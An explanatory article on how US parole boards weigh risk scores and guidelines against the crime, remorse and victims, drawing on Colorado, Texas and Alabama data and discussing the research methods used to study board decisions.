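# How parole board members weigh risk scores against the crime, remorse and victims

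## What does a parole board decide, and what does a risk score tell it?

Parole is supervised, conditional release from prison before a sentence ends. Under discretionary parole, a board decides whether to release a prisoner once they become eligible. Under mandatory parole, the law fixes a release date, and the board can typically stop the release only by showing that the person is a danger to the public. In *The Psychology of Parole Decision-Making*, Miller, Yelderman and colleagues (2024) call discretionary parole the most widely cited route to parole in the United States today.

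Discretionary parole is possible only when a sentence leaves the release date open. State law and the sentence fix an eligibility date, and from then on the parole board can release the prisoner. If it never does, the prisoner stays until the sentence ends, which for someone serving life may mean dying in prison. In *Parole in Perspective*, a two-part survey for the Prison Policy Initiative (a research group that campaigns for less imprisonment), Wang (2025) counted 35 US states that keep discretionary parole for many or most prison sentences. Her count includes California, which ended it for most prisoners in 1977 but still held over 6,000 hearings in 2024. She also cites an estimate by the Council of State Governments that more than 200,000 people in US prisons are already past their eligibility date.

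Boards do other work too. In Colorado, members set the conditions parolees must obey and hold the hearings that can send them back to prison, according to the Colorado State Board of Parole's *Annual Report* (2025).

### Who decides, and on what papers

In 34 of the 35 states, the governor helps choose board members, and in 26 of those another authority, typically the state senate, must confirm them. In Michigan, the head of the prison department picks the whole board. Boards range from three members in Alabama to 21 in California, and terms from two to seven years. Wang found that 17 states list law enforcement as a qualifying background and seven require at least one member to have it. Georgia sets no qualifications, and no state reserves a seat for someone who has been in prison.

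The full board rarely sits together. In Colorado one member usually conducts the hearing and a second has to agree. Rhode Island requires a majority of its seven members for most prisoners, and all seven for anyone serving life. Alabama, Georgia and Texas hold no hearing that the applicant can attend. A decision on papers alone, with no interview, is called a file review, and some states that hold hearings also use it. *Analysis of Colorado State Board of Parole Decisions* (Ford, 2025), which gives the state's official count, reports that file reviews accounted for 19% of Colorado's regular hearings in the year to June 2023, up from 2.8% nine years earlier.

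What members read depends on the state, but Colorado's list is a fair guide. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Parole guidelines*, the board must weigh at least eleven things:

- the victim's statement, and any threats or harassment of the victim during the sentence
- the risk score, and a separate assessment of needs such as drug treatment
- progress in programs and treatment, schooling, and conduct in prison
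- the parole plan, and statements from people who offer support or a job
- aggravating and mitigating facts from the criminal case
- any escape, or attempt at one, while under supervision in the community

Texas panel members also consider information from judges, prosecutors, sheriffs and police chiefs.

The board judges all this against a legal standard. In the second part of her survey, Wang found that 24 of the 35 states require some version of "a reasonable probability" that the applicant will obey the law. Other states require that the person not become a "menace to society" (Michigan) or that they lead "a correct life" (South Carolina). Wang objects that these standards are so vague that they let boards refuse nearly anyone. The burden of meeting the standard generally falls on the applicant. Ten states reverse that burden for some prisoners, usually only those with particular crimes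 or records.

A person refused parole may wait years for another hearing. Colorado, Hawaii, Mississippi, Vermont and Wyoming hold one at least once a year, but Georgia can make the person wait up to eight years and California up to 15. Texas Policy Research's *89th Legislature SB 1506*, an analysis of a 2025 bill to loosen the Texas rule, gives the wait there at the time as one year, one to five years or one to ten years, depending on the crime. A single refusal can therefore add more prison time than many entire sentences. Refusal is also common. Wang gives grant rates (the share of decisions that end in release) from 76% in Wyoming to 4% in South Carolina, but warns that states count hearings differently.

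### How a risk score works

A risk score is a number or band that fixed rules produce from recorded facts. It gives the reoffending rate of people with similar records. Static items, such as age at first arrest, describe the past and cannot improve, while dynamic items, such as drug use or attitude, can change. According to the CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020), the distinguishing feature of the third generation of these tools is the use of dynamic items, so a person's score may change as the person does.

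Colorado's current scale, the Colorado Division of Criminal Justice's *Colorado Actuarial Risk Assessment Scale* (2025), has twelve items. A prisoner can never undo five of them: age at first arrest, number of prior cases, past escapes, the class of the most serious crime, and whether that crime was a property crime. The other seven are current age, substance abuse, gang membership, custody level, prison rule violations in the last two years, parole revocations for technical violations in the last five, and "criminal attitudes". Scoring that last item takes judgment. An assessor gives 0 to a prisoner who "shows genuine remorse and accepts responsibility" and 2 to one who minimizes the crime. A board member who looks at the score and then marks the prisoner down for lack of remorse may therefore count remorse twice. If a record is missing, the scale uses the average or most common value, so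 a prisoner with no recorded current age is scored as 36.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a superseded version, the Colorado Division of Criminal Justice's *2008 Colorado Actuarial Risk Assessment Scale (CARAS)* (2008), which gave points for each answer. Someone with no convictions for breaking prison rules got 6 points on that item, and someone with ten or more got 12. Someone with no arrest before age 16 got 11, and someone with one got 17. Ten or more disciplinary convictions therefore added 6 points, and so did an arrest at 15, which no amount of good behavior could remove.

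The scale's developers then divide the totals into bands and check how many people in each band reoffend. Ford gives the observed reoffending rates over five years after release for the version in use in 2022–23. The current version sorts people by predicted probability instead of points.

| Band | Observed reoffending, previous version | Predicted probability, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 14.7% | up to 28% |
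| Low | 28.1% | 28% to 39% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 39% to 51% |
| High | 63.2% | 51% to 62% |
| Very high | 77.8% | over 62% |

"Reoffending" here includes any arrest, any felony filing and any technical violation, meaning a breach of a parole condition that is not a new crime. Some of the 14.7% counted as reoffending in the lowest band may only have missed appointments. Other places define the term more narrowly, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the definition.

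Ford reports an AUC of 0.75 for the previous version of the tool. AUC measures how well a score ranks people. If you pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not, an AUC of 0.75 means the reoffender will have the higher score about three times in four. Random scores would do so half the time, so the tool is much better than chance but still ranks many pairs wrongly.

The reoffending rate of a whole group is its base rate. In a hypothetical band of 1,000 prisoners with a base rate of 15%, about 150 will reoffend and 850 will not. A board member can't tell from the band which prisoners will reoffend, because all 1,000 are in it. If the board refuses everyone parole, it holds about 850 people who would not have reoffended. If it refuses 100 of them at random, it holds about 15 who would have reoffended and 85 who would not.

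Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a member's instinct in interviews correctly flags 60% of future reoffenders and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else. The member will flag 90 people correctly and 255 incorrectly, so about three in four of those flagged would not have reoffended. The instinct is informative, since 26% of the flagged group reoffend, compared with 15% of the whole band. But most refusals based on it would still be mistakes, because so few people in the band reoffend.

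A risk score doesn't settle whether a prisoner meets the legal standard. An 85% chance of staying out of trouble sounds like "a reasonable probability", and perhaps 60% does too. The phrase contains no number, and choosing one means judging how much risk the public should bear.

### From score to recommendation

Many boards use a guideline, which is a worksheet or matrix that combines the risk score with other items and produces advice. The other items matter a lot, as the Texas example shows.

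Texas staff first add up risk points, 0 to 10 for static factors and 0 to 9 for dynamic ones, and sort the prisoner into a risk level, with separate cut-offs for men and women. Then they look up the severity class of the crime, from low (credit card abuse, for instance) to highest (capital murder). The two together give a guideline score from 1 to 7. This is the matrix for men in the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines Annual Report FY 2025* (2026):

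| Severity of crime | Highest risk (10+ points) | High risk (7–9) | Moderate risk (4–6) | Low risk (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Moderate | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Low | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Take two men with five risk points each. The one with a low-severity crime lands at level 6, where the recommended approval rate is 45% to 70%. The one in the highest severity class lands at level 2, where it is 15% to 35%. Their risk points are identical. The board describes the 1-to-7 scale as running from the poorest to the greatest probability of success on parole, but that can't be quite right, because a low-risk man with a capital murder conviction scores 3 and a high-risk man who abused credit cards scores 4. The scale mixes a forecast with a view about the crime. (The crime also counts once already, among the static risk factors.)

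Colorado's guideline combines the prisoner's risk band with a rating of their readiness for release. Four of its thirteen inputs are the hearing member's own ratings, so a member's agreement with the guideline partly reflects those ratings.

A departure, or override, is a decision that goes against the guideline recommendation, or against the plain reading of the risk score where there is no guideline. It can go two ways:

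- A **departure toward denial** means refusing a prisoner whom the score or guideline favored.
- A **departure toward release** means releasing a prisoner whom the score or guideline disfavored.

In Colorado's official reports, a "release departure" is a refusal of parole against advice to release, the reverse of what most readers would expect. Board members there must give a reason whenever they depart from the advice they are given.

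The Texas guidelines recommend a range of approval rates for each level, rather than a yes or no for each prisoner. So a single vote can't strictly depart from them. Only the approval rate of the board, or of one of its members, can fall outside the range. Texas panels may vote outside the guidelines whenever they think a case merits it. A few states give the score more force. In Hawaii the board must release a prisoner whom the assessment rates low-risk, unless certain exceptions apply or the board can show good cause not to. In Louisiana a score can bar a prisoner from parole.

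### Dangerous, or not yet punished enough?

A parole board member may be deciding whether a person is likely to commit another crime or whether they have been punished enough for the last one. A risk score is relevant only to the first question.

Colorado law requires the parole board to consider risk before anything else in every release decision. New York's standard covers both risk and the seriousness of the crime. The board may release someone only if there is a reasonable probability that the person will obey the law and if release will not "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". A 2015 State Senate bill would have removed the second condition, but the condition was still in force in 2019, when judges quoted it in *Matter of Karimzada v New York State Bd. of Parole*, the appeal of a man whom the board had again denied release and ordered held for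 another 24 months. Wang lists five more states whose guidelines have similar wording: Alaska, Missouri, Montana, Rhode Island and Tennessee.

She thinks the judge has already dealt with the crime at sentencing and the board should consider only what has happened since. The counterargument is that an open-ended sentence leaves somebody to decide when the punishment is sufficient, and that in these states the legislature has told the board to consider this. Whichever view is right, boards do act on it. In January 2024, the Virginia Parole Board granted parole to 2 of 311 people. The most common reasons for refusal in its *Annual Consideration/Reason Statistics* for that month include two that don't involve predicting what the prisoner will do: that the prisoner should serve more of the sentence, and that release would diminish the seriousness of the crime.

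Risk and deserved punishment can point to opposite decisions. Wang cites research that people in prison for violent crimes have the lowest reoffending rates of any group, so the prisoners whose crimes seem to call for the most punishment may often be among the safer ones to release. A member who denies parole to such a person may fully accept the risk score, but the decision will still count as a departure toward denial, just as it would if the member thought the score was wrong and the prisoner was dangerous. The stated reason doesn't always make the difference clear. "Serious nature and circumstances of your offense", another of Virginia's common grounds, could come from a member who fears another crime or from one who thinks the prisoner hasn't been punished enough.

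## How can researchers find out what moved a board member?

The simplest way is to ask the members. Surveys work well for plain facts about practice. *Philosophies and Decision Making in Parole Board Members* (Ruhland, 2020) reports that in 2015 every US board in a state with open-ended sentences told the Robina Institute, a criminal justice research center, that it used a risk assessment. But members can truthfully say they use the score whether they follow it or only glance at it.

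Ruhland reanalyzed interviews with board members to learn how they understood the factors they weigh. Studies of files had already established which factors matter, she argues, but not what members take them to mean. If one member thinks rehabilitation means finishing every program and another thinks it means a change of attitude, they may decide differently on the same file, and it's hard to discover why without talking to them. Interviews are much weaker evidence of what decided a particular case, because people don't always know, and members are unlikely to volunteer that a prisoner's race mattered.

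Researchers can watch hearings instead of relying on what members say about themselves, though members may behave better with a visitor in the room. Observers can note tone, interruptions and how much time the questions spend on the crime, but they usually can't watch members reach a decision. According to *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, commissioners in California deliberate in private, and only the victim's family and, with permission, journalists may attend the hearing. Researchers can't use this method for file reviews, which involve no hearing.

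### Reading transcripts

California must make a transcript of each hearing public, and most transcripts run to 100–150 pages. Researchers can code them by answering a fixed list of questions about each one. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) lists four earlier California studies that coded between 103 and 754 hearings each, out of the thousands held every year. The results came out two to six years after the hearings, and by then the legislature had changed some of the rules.

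Bell and colleagues obtained 35,105 transcripts. Their annotators needed about 40 minutes to answer over 100 questions on each one, so coding them all by hand would take one person more than eleven years of full-time work. Researchers can instead have people code a sample and train software on it to code the rest. The software of 2021 could find the presiding commissioner's name but had trouble determining whether the prisoner was on drugs during the crime, because a transcript may also mention drugs in connection with the prisoner's family, dealing or life in prison. Language models have improved a lot since then, but people still have to check their answers. Hong's *Project Recon* (2023) covers all 35,105 hearings, and she reran its main regression on only the 688 transcripts that people had labeled by hand.

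Transcripts also contain the member's reasons, but these are unreliable. Bell and colleagues describe a prisoner whose account of the crime stayed the same across two hearings. One commissioner refused parole in 2016, saying that the prisoner contested part of the offense, and another granted it in 2017, saying that the prisoner did not. Bell and colleagues think it plausible that the first commissioner had already decided to refuse for some other reason, and that this affected how he interpreted the account.

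Counting the reasons that members write down can badly mislead researchers. In a made-up example, a member refuses 50 of 100 prisoners purely because of their crimes, then writes "lacks insight" in 45 of the refusals and 5 of the grants. A researcher who counts the phrase will find that 90% of prisoners described as lacking insight were refused, against 10% of the rest, and will conclude that insight almost entirely determined the decisions, though it played no part. A coder, whether a person or software, can avoid this error by judging the prisoner's words without seeing the decision. Software can also pick up things that a member would never put on a form. Bell and colleagues' program found a commissioner calling a prisoner a "smart ass".

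Some researchers read only refusals, as the Vera Institute of Justice did with 168 New York transcripts. Such a sample is good for learning how members justify a refusal, but not for working out what separates refusals from grants. Suppose that 70% of the refused prisoners in a sample are low-risk. The board might be ignoring the score. If 700 of 1,000 applicants are low-risk and the board refuses 60% of everybody, 420 of its 600 refusals will be of low-risk people. But if 900 of the 1,000 are low-risk, and the board refuses 210 of them and 90 of the 100 others, the share is also 70%, even though this board refuses higher-risk prisoners almost four times as often as low-risk ones.

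### Comparing case files

Researchers usually use regression, a statistical method that estimates how the chance of release varies with one recorded factor while the others stay constant. It can analyze thousands of real decisions. But the effects of factors that often occur together are hard to separate, as when grave crimes bring both long sentences and victims who attend the hearing.

Victims' attendance can seem to influence a board when only the gravity of the crime does. In a hypothetical group of 200 prisoners, half committed grave crimes, and victims attend 90 of the hearings for grave crimes and 10 of the others. The board refuses parole in 80% of the grave cases and 40% of the others, whether or not victims attend. It therefore refuses 76% of the prisoners whose victims attended and 44% of those whose victims did not. Controlling for gravity in a regression removes this false effect,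 but it leaves only ten grave cases without a victim present to compare with the other 90, so a couple of unusual decisions can swing the estimate. If the researcher records gravity only as murder or not murder, and victims tend to attend for the most brutal murders, part of the false effect returns.

Files also omit things that can influence the board. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files. Thirty lose their temper in the interview, and the board refuses all of them, along with 20 of the other 70. To a researcher who has only the files, the board appears to have refused half of a set of identical cases at random. If the prisoners who could pay a lawyer had rehearsed and kept calm, the researcher may attribute their success to the lawyers' arguments. A transcript records what prisoners say but not their facial expressions, which can sway a member even though Ruhland notes that there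 is no evidence that demeanor reveals remorse. Some hearings also involve confidential information, and Hong reran her regression without those hearings.

Even a model that predicts decisions well may misdescribe them. Bell and colleagues fitted two decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, to the same sample of California hearings from 2014–15. One starts with whether a psychologist had rated the prisoner low-risk, and the other with whether the prisoner had broken a prison rule in the last five years. Both predict outcomes about equally well, so a reader could conclude that the board looks first at risk or first at conduct, depending on the tree. Bell and colleagues say that almost no established measures exist for choosing between them.

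Members' motives are even harder to establish. Ruhland cites a 1974 study in which Scott found that prisoners who had committed more serious crimes served longer. Scott concluded that members seemed to want prisoners to suffer in proportion to the crime, but fear that those prisoners would reoffend would explain the pattern just as well.

### Invented cases and official logs

An experiment avoids much of this problem. The researcher writes an invented case file, changes one item in half the copies, say by adding an apology, and hands them out at random. If the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the apology must be the reason, because nothing else differs systematically. Miller and colleagues cite experiments on the prisoner's race, religious conversion and mental health, and on the timing of an apology.

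Made-up cases on paper are less realistic than hearings. The prisoner can't cry or lose their temper, no victim is in the room, and the member doesn't risk bad press by granting release. There are also few real members to study. Even an experiment on all 21 members of California's board, the largest, would compare only ten people with eleven. If four of the ten refused parole in one version of a case and six of the eleven refused it in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. Many researchers instead use students or other stand-ins, who may not decide as members do.

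Official logs record real decisions, including those where members knowingly went against advice. Colorado, for example, requires members to give a reason for every departure. But members write their reasons after making up their minds, and they can keep some departures out of the log because the advice depends partly on their own ratings. Suppose a member wants to refuse 100 prisoners whose scores favor release. If the member marks 40 of them as unready and the advice for those 40 changes to "deny", the log will contain only 60 departures.

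Stated reasons are most believable when they don't make the board look good. Wang found that the Montana board cited "Strong Objection from Criminal Justice Agencies" when denying people parole. The board had no obvious reason to invent this explanation, since such objections aren't among the factors in the state's statute.

### Selective labels

Researchers also have difficulty judging whether the members were right, because they can see whether a released prisoner reoffends but not what a refused prisoner would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the board's decisions determine which cases have an outcome to study.

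Suppose a board releases 600 of 1,000 prisoners with low risk scores, and 60 of the 600 reoffend. If the other 400 were like them, 40 would have reoffended, and the board kept 360 people in prison who would not have. But if members noticed warning signs that the file doesn't record, perhaps 120 of the 400 would have reoffended. Researchers can't tell these two cases apart from the data on the 600, which would be the same in both.

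One partial solution, used in bail research, is to compare strict and lenient judges. Researchers fit a prediction on the people whom strict judges released, then check it on the larger group whom lenient judges released. Laqueur and Copus (2022) point out in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* that this method can't check predictions beyond the release rate of the most lenient decider. If that person grants parole to 40% of applicants, researchers can't observe how the other 60% would have behaved on release. Laqueur and Copus couldn't use the method because their New York data didn't identify the commissioners.

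They had built a risk model from people whom the New York board released between 2012 and 2015, and they looked for other ways to test it on people like those the board had refused:

- **Prisoners whose sentences ran out.** The board had refused 6,784 people who later left prison at the end of their sentences. The model was accurate for arrests in general, but it predicted a violent felony arrest within three years for 9% of them, and the real figure was 11.7%.
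- **A sudden rise in releases.** The grant rate went from about 20% to 31% in 2017, apparently without any change in the prisoners. The model predicted that 15% of those released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the whole gap came from people whom the earlier board would have refused, their arrest rate was about 50% higher than predicted.
- **Second hearings.** For prisoners whom the board had refused, a separate model of the board's decisions gave an average 20% chance of parole at the first hearing. At the second, 24% got it. If the board had strong reasons against them that the data lacked, fewer should have succeeded.

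So the refused prisoners seem to have been somewhat riskier than their files suggested. Laqueur and Copus allow for this by repeating their calculations with the risk of refused prisoners set as high as double the prediction. The check on expired sentences can't cover prisoners serving life, because their sentences never expire.

### The outcome test

Researchers can also use the outcomes of released prisoners to test for racial discrimination. The economist Gary Becker suggested that if banks discriminate against minority borrowers, those borrowers should default less often, because only the safest get loans. Mechoulan and Sahuguet (2011), in *Assessing Racial Discrimination in Parole Release*, apply this outcome test to parole. If a board demands a lower risk from one group than from another, the people it releases from that group should violate parole less often. The researcher doesn't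 need to know everything the board knew, whereas in a regression, an apparent effect of race may really come from schooling or the quality of the lawyer if nobody recorded those.

Comparing the reoffending rates of released prisoners can mislead when groups have different spreads of risk. Suppose a board releases everyone with a risk below 30%, whatever their race. In group A, 50 prisoners have a 5% risk and 50 have a 25% risk, so 15% of those released will reoffend. In group B, 10 have a 5% risk and 90 have a 25% risk, so 23% will. The board has applied the same standard to both groups, yet the comparison suggests that it favored B. The comparison can suggest this even when the board is harsher on B. If it released only those below 20% from B, and everyone it released from B had an 18% risk, B's rate would still exceed A's 15%. The board's standard is the highest risk it will accept, but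 the researcher sees only the average among those released. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

Mechoulan and Sahuguet answer that boards choose when to release people as well as whom. Prisoners who serve more of their sentence inside have less time on parole in which to violate it, so their risk of violation falls. A board that cared about violations would release each prisoner as soon as that risk became acceptable. Everyone it released would then be close to the highest risk it accepts, and their average violation rate would be a fair guide to the board's standard. If so, time served should not predict violations among people with the same sentence. In US records from 1983 to 2003, time served barely predicted violations where boards had discretion, but it did predict them under mandatory release.

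In *Testing for Racial Prejudice in the Parole Board Release Process*, Anwar and Fang (2015) designed another test, meant to hold up despite the problem, and ran it on Pennsylvania releases. A working version of the paper uses only prisoners whom the board released strictly between their minimum and maximum sentences. This restriction makes sense because someone released on the first possible day may have been far below the release threshold, and someone held to the last day may never have crossed it.

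These tests can also mislead if police or parole officers watch one group more closely, because that group's recorded violation rate will rise whatever the board did. Mechoulan and Sahuguet try to rule this out by comparing people whom boards released with people released under mandatory parole, since officers have no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

Laqueur and Copus raise a more basic objection: a board that isn't deciding on risk has no risk threshold to find. Suppose members hold people convicted of murder longer as punishment, and these people rarely reoffend. A group with many of them will seem to have been held to a stricter standard of risk, even though the members weren't considering risk.

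### What boards keep to themselves

Every method except the invented case file needs some cooperation from boards or access to their records. In a 2025 count, Wang found that only 15 of the 35 states with discretionary parole publish individual decisions, and in Arkansas and Oklahoma people have to search for them by name. Only Massachusetts, Montana, Rhode Island and Utah publish any reasons for refusing parole. Utah's reasons are very limited, and Massachusetts publishes individual decisions only for life sentences. Colorado and Texas explain their guidelines in detail but publish neither individual decisions nor reasons, though Texas, like Oklahoma, releases its board members' overall voting records. Bell and colleagues point out that Georgia law classifies the parole board's information as "confidential state secrets".

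This skews the research toward the few places that have data. California's transcripts are the richest source, but the ones Hong analyzed all come from hearings for people serving life sentences, who are not typical prisoners.

Even in California, Bell and colleagues had to sue for data on prisoners' race, which the state's prison department had withheld. They paused their work for about nine months of negotiation before filing the lawsuit, which they won in 2020. An official also asked them to drop a researcher who had published evidence of racial disparity in parole, and recommended the board's own general counsel as a replacement, but they declined.

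## How often do boards depart from the score, and in which direction?

Colorado publishes the fullest record of departures, because state law requires a yearly report to the legislature on the board's decisions. In the year to June 2023, members went against the guideline in 30.5% of the 3,553 regular hearings that Ford analyzed. In 934 of those 1,085 departures (86%), the board refused to release someone the guideline favored releasing, and in only 151 did it release someone the guideline did not favor releasing. Much of this imbalance follows from how few people the board released in total, and some comes from the way the guideline turns facts into a recommendation, so it is weaker evidence that the board distrusts good scores than it first appears.

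### How Colorado's guideline produces its advice

Ford (2012), in *Overview*, a guide to the instrument, lists its thirteen items, eight for risk and five for readiness.

The risk side starts with the prisoner's band on the state's risk scale, which gives 1 point for very low and 5 for very high. A conviction in prison for harassing a victim adds 4 points. Other recent rule violations add 2 or 4, depending on their class, and an escape or attempted escape adds 2. A clean recent record takes off up to 0.75 points. Being 60 or older takes off 2 points, and so does a medical condition that makes reoffending less likely. The member conducting the hearing can take off 1 point by rating the prisoner as manageable in the community. A total below 2 means very low risk, and 5 or more means very high.

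The guideline's risk level can differ a lot from the band on the risk scale. For example, a 62-year-old in the high band with a clean recent record starts with 4 points and ends with 1.25, which is very low risk under the guideline.

Readiness is an average of five numbers. Two come from a standard questionnaire about needs such as work, housing and drug use, and neither can exceed 3. The other three are the board member's own ratings of the prisoner's programs, treatment and parole plan, each from 1 to 5. An average below 2 means low readiness.

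The guideline then combines five levels of risk with three of readiness and marks each of the fifteen combinations "release" or "defer" (Colorado's word for refusing parole until the next hearing). It advises release for everyone at very low risk and deferral for everyone at very high risk, regardless of readiness. It advises releasing people at low or medium risk only if their readiness is at least medium, and people at high risk only if their readiness is high.

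Suppose a prisoner in the medium band of the risk scale has a clean recent record. That gives him 2.25 risk points, which makes him low risk. He scores 1 on each questionnaire item, and the board member rates his programs, treatment and parole plan as "weak", worth 2 points each. His readiness score is 1.6, so the advice is to refuse parole. If the member had rated the parole plan "acceptable", worth 4.5 points, his readiness score would have been 2.1 and the advice would have been to release him. Rating him as manageable in the community would also have changed the advice to release, by moving him down to very low risk. Ratings like these probably raise the published agreement rate, though nobody knows by how much.

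The guideline is also only partly a forecast. Ford notes that a state commission based its design on policy choices rather than empirical testing, and he insists that its advice is not a standard for judging members' decisions. Members also consider factors it leaves out, such as how much treatment a prisoner has received and how they did on probation. The state planned to add more of these factors but suspended the project in May 2021.

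### What members did with the advice

These decisions are from the year to June 2023. They exclude people the state labels sex offenders, who have separate criteria, and full-board reviews, where grants were about twice as common.

| | Guideline favored release | Guideline favored refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board released | 1,033 | 151 | 1,184 |
| Board refused | 934 | 1,435 | 2,369 |
| Total | 1,967 | 1,586 | 3,553 |

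When the guideline favored refusal, members refused 90.5% of the time. When it favored release, they released 52.5% of the time, which is barely more than a coin toss. (One passage in Ford's report gives 40.4% as the share of decisions that were refusals against the advice. The correct figure is 26.3%, and 40.4% is the share in which members followed advice to refuse.)

The board released 53% of people at very low risk and 12% of those at very high risk. Risk mattered much less between those extremes, where the board released 31% of people at low risk, 28% at medium and 25% at high.

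Of the 934 refusals, 378 had small consequences because the prisoner's mandatory release date would arrive before the next hearing, so the member let the sentence run to that date. Ford reports that the board finds it complicated to process a release so close to the end. Without those cases, 556 departures toward denial remain against 151 toward release, and the share toward denial falls from 86% to 79%. Some of the 151 releases were also delayed and conditional. A release may take effect months later, after the prisoner finishes a program, and the board can reverse it if they don't.

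Members can also avoid the guideline by using a bypass button that stops the system from producing any advice. They did this in 97 more hearings, nearly all of them file reviews, and refused parole to 83 of those people. None of these refusals could count as a departure.

### Would a lottery look any different?

The board released only a third of applicants, so it would have refused most of the people the guideline favored even if it had ignored the guideline. If it had picked the 1,184 people it released at random, about 655 would have been people the guideline favored and 529 people it disfavored. It would also have refused about 1,312 people the guideline favored. That would have made about 1,841 departures, 71% of them toward denial.

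The real board agreed with the guideline 69.5% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a lottery. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (69.5 − 48.2) / (100 − 48.2), or about 0.41. A kappa of 0 would mean the board agreed with the guideline no more often than the lottery, and 1 would mean that it always agreed.

But the board could not have reached 1 while releasing only 1,184 people, since the guideline favored 1,967. The difference is 783, and it fixes the imbalance between the two kinds of departure. Whichever 1,184 people the board chose, there would have been exactly 783 more departures toward denial than toward release. (The real figures are 934 and 151, and 934 minus 151 is 783.)

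Although 86% of departures were toward denial, this doesn't show that Colorado's members ignored the guideline. If the board had released the same number of people, 1,184, but chosen them all from those the guideline favored, it would still have made 783 departures, all toward denial. A higher share of departures toward denial can therefore be a sign that members followed the guideline more closely. Of the 1,184 people the board actually released, the guideline favored 1,033, which is about 71% of the way from the 655 expected under a lottery to the full 1,184.

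The board was much stricter than the guideline, releasing three people for every five the guideline favored for release. Because of selective labels, these figures can't show which was more accurate.

### The reasons members entered

Members usually gave several reasons for a departure. Ford sorted these reasons into seven types for each direction, and the types are roughly the same in both directions. The table gives the share of departures in which members mentioned each type of reason.

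| Subject of the reason | Refused against the advice (934) | Released against the advice (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, either a concern or a sign that it had fallen | 84% | 47% |
| Treatment | 52% | 48% |
| Parole plan | 30% | 70% |
| Attitude, or how the prisoner came across | 29% | 42% |
| Time served, or a release date close at hand | 24% | 6% |
| Placement in the community | 16% | 41% |
| Programs | 13% | 36% |

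Ford's "risk" group of reasons for refusal includes the crime of conviction, along with high risk scores, conduct in prison and earlier failures under supervision. A member who thought the crime deserved more years could end up in this group, so the 84% doesn't necessarily mean that members forecast more crime than the score did. Members mentioned this group of concerns 79% of the time even for the 446 refused people with the best profiles, those at low or very low risk with medium or high readiness.

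Treatment and the parole plan are puzzling reasons for departing from the guideline, because the member has already rated both within it. The design of the matrix partly explains this. Two-thirds of the people refused against the advice were at very low risk, where the advice is to release whatever the readiness rating. A member who thinks such a person needs more treatment can lower the treatment rating, but the advice will not change, so the member can refuse parole only by departing from it. About half of these people had a low readiness rating. Similarly, 95 of the 151 people released against the advice were at very high risk, where even a perfect parole plan can't produce advice to release.

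Many of Colorado's departures therefore come from disagreement over how much readiness should count, and would have happened even if every member had believed the risk score. If the matrix had required some readiness from everyone, the same decisions would have produced fewer departures.

### Alabama's changing guidelines

Alabama did change its guidelines, and its rate of agreement rose enormously.

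The state's board granted parole in 55% of cases in the 2017 fiscal year and 8% in 2023, according to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026). The bureau is the agency that prepares cases for the board and publishes its figures. During the years of low grant rates, the guidelines kept favoring release for most applicants. The board's "conformance rate" is supposed to show how often it followed them:

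| | May 2020 | July 2020 | May 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines favored release | 78% | 69% | 79% | 13% |
| Board granted parole | 9% | 21% | 18% | 21% |
| Published conformance or "concurrence" | 31% | 52% | 22% | 87% |

The 2020 figures come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guideline Conformance Rate by Month* (2020), and they make sense if conformance means the share of all decisions, including refusals, that matched the guidelines. In May 2020 the guidelines favored refusing 22% of applicants. If the board refused all of them, and all of its grants (9%) went to people the guidelines favored, conformance would be 22% plus 9%, or 31%, which is the published figure. The same calculation for July gives 21% plus 31%, or 52%, which also matches the published figure. This suggests that almost every departure in those months was toward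 denial.

The 2025 figure probably doesn't measure the same thing. Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles releases May statistics* gives 33 grants in 187 hearings, with release recommended in 79% of them, or about 148. For 22% of all decisions to match the guidelines, the board would have had to release about 12% of the people recommended for release and 40% of the others, which is hard to believe. But 33 grants is 22% of 148, so the 2025 rate is probably grants as a share of recommended grants, which leaves out refusals that followed the guidelines. By the 2020 method, conformance in May 2025 could have been as high as 39%. That would still be low, but comparing 52% with 22% would overstate how far the board had moved.

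Legislators noticed the gap and passed a budget amendment that required a revised scoring system and threatened to withhold funding without one. Representative Chris England, a Democrat, complained that the resulting draft guidelines seemed to fit the board's low grant rate. "We shouldn't be creating guidelines to increase our conformance rate," he said. In July 2025 the board announced its new version, which has a neutral category for applicants whose scores are evenly balanced. According to Alabama Political Reporter's *Parole Board updates guidelines to refine decision-making process* (2025), the board relies more on the full file and the hearing in neutral cases.

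The share of applicants that the guidelines favored then fell from 79% to 13%. The grant rate barely changed, with 455 grants in 2,214 hearings over the nine months to June 2026. It was still 20.3% through August, according to ALPRP's *Alabama Corrections Data & Accountability*, an unofficial site that compiles the state's reports. Concurrence, which the bureau now defines as the share of decisions that matched the guidelines, was 87%. England's complaint looks justified in that the agreement came from changing the guidelines to be closer to the board's decisions. These figures don't show whether the old guidelines should have favored release for four applicants in five.

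The board now grants parole more often than its guidelines suggest. If the 87% concurrence rate covers every hearing, about four in five departures were toward release. But that share is doubtful, because the guidelines neither favor nor disfavor release for people with neutral scores, so granting them parole isn't a departure. For June 2026, the bureau gives concurrence rates of 94% and 69%, apparently for suggested refusals and suggested grants. Those rates imply about 22 grants, but the board made 30, and the other eight or so may have gone to people with neutral scores.

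Alabama's guidelines combine risk with other things, so it's worth asking what happened to low-risk prisoners in particular. The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Yearly Totals Parole Decision Outcomes & Guideline Conformance* (2020) gives grant rates by risk band for the fiscal year up to July 30, 2020:

| Risk band | Decisions | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 420 | 19% |
| Moderate | 481 | 25% |
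| High | 570 | 12% |
| Very high | 179 | 16% |

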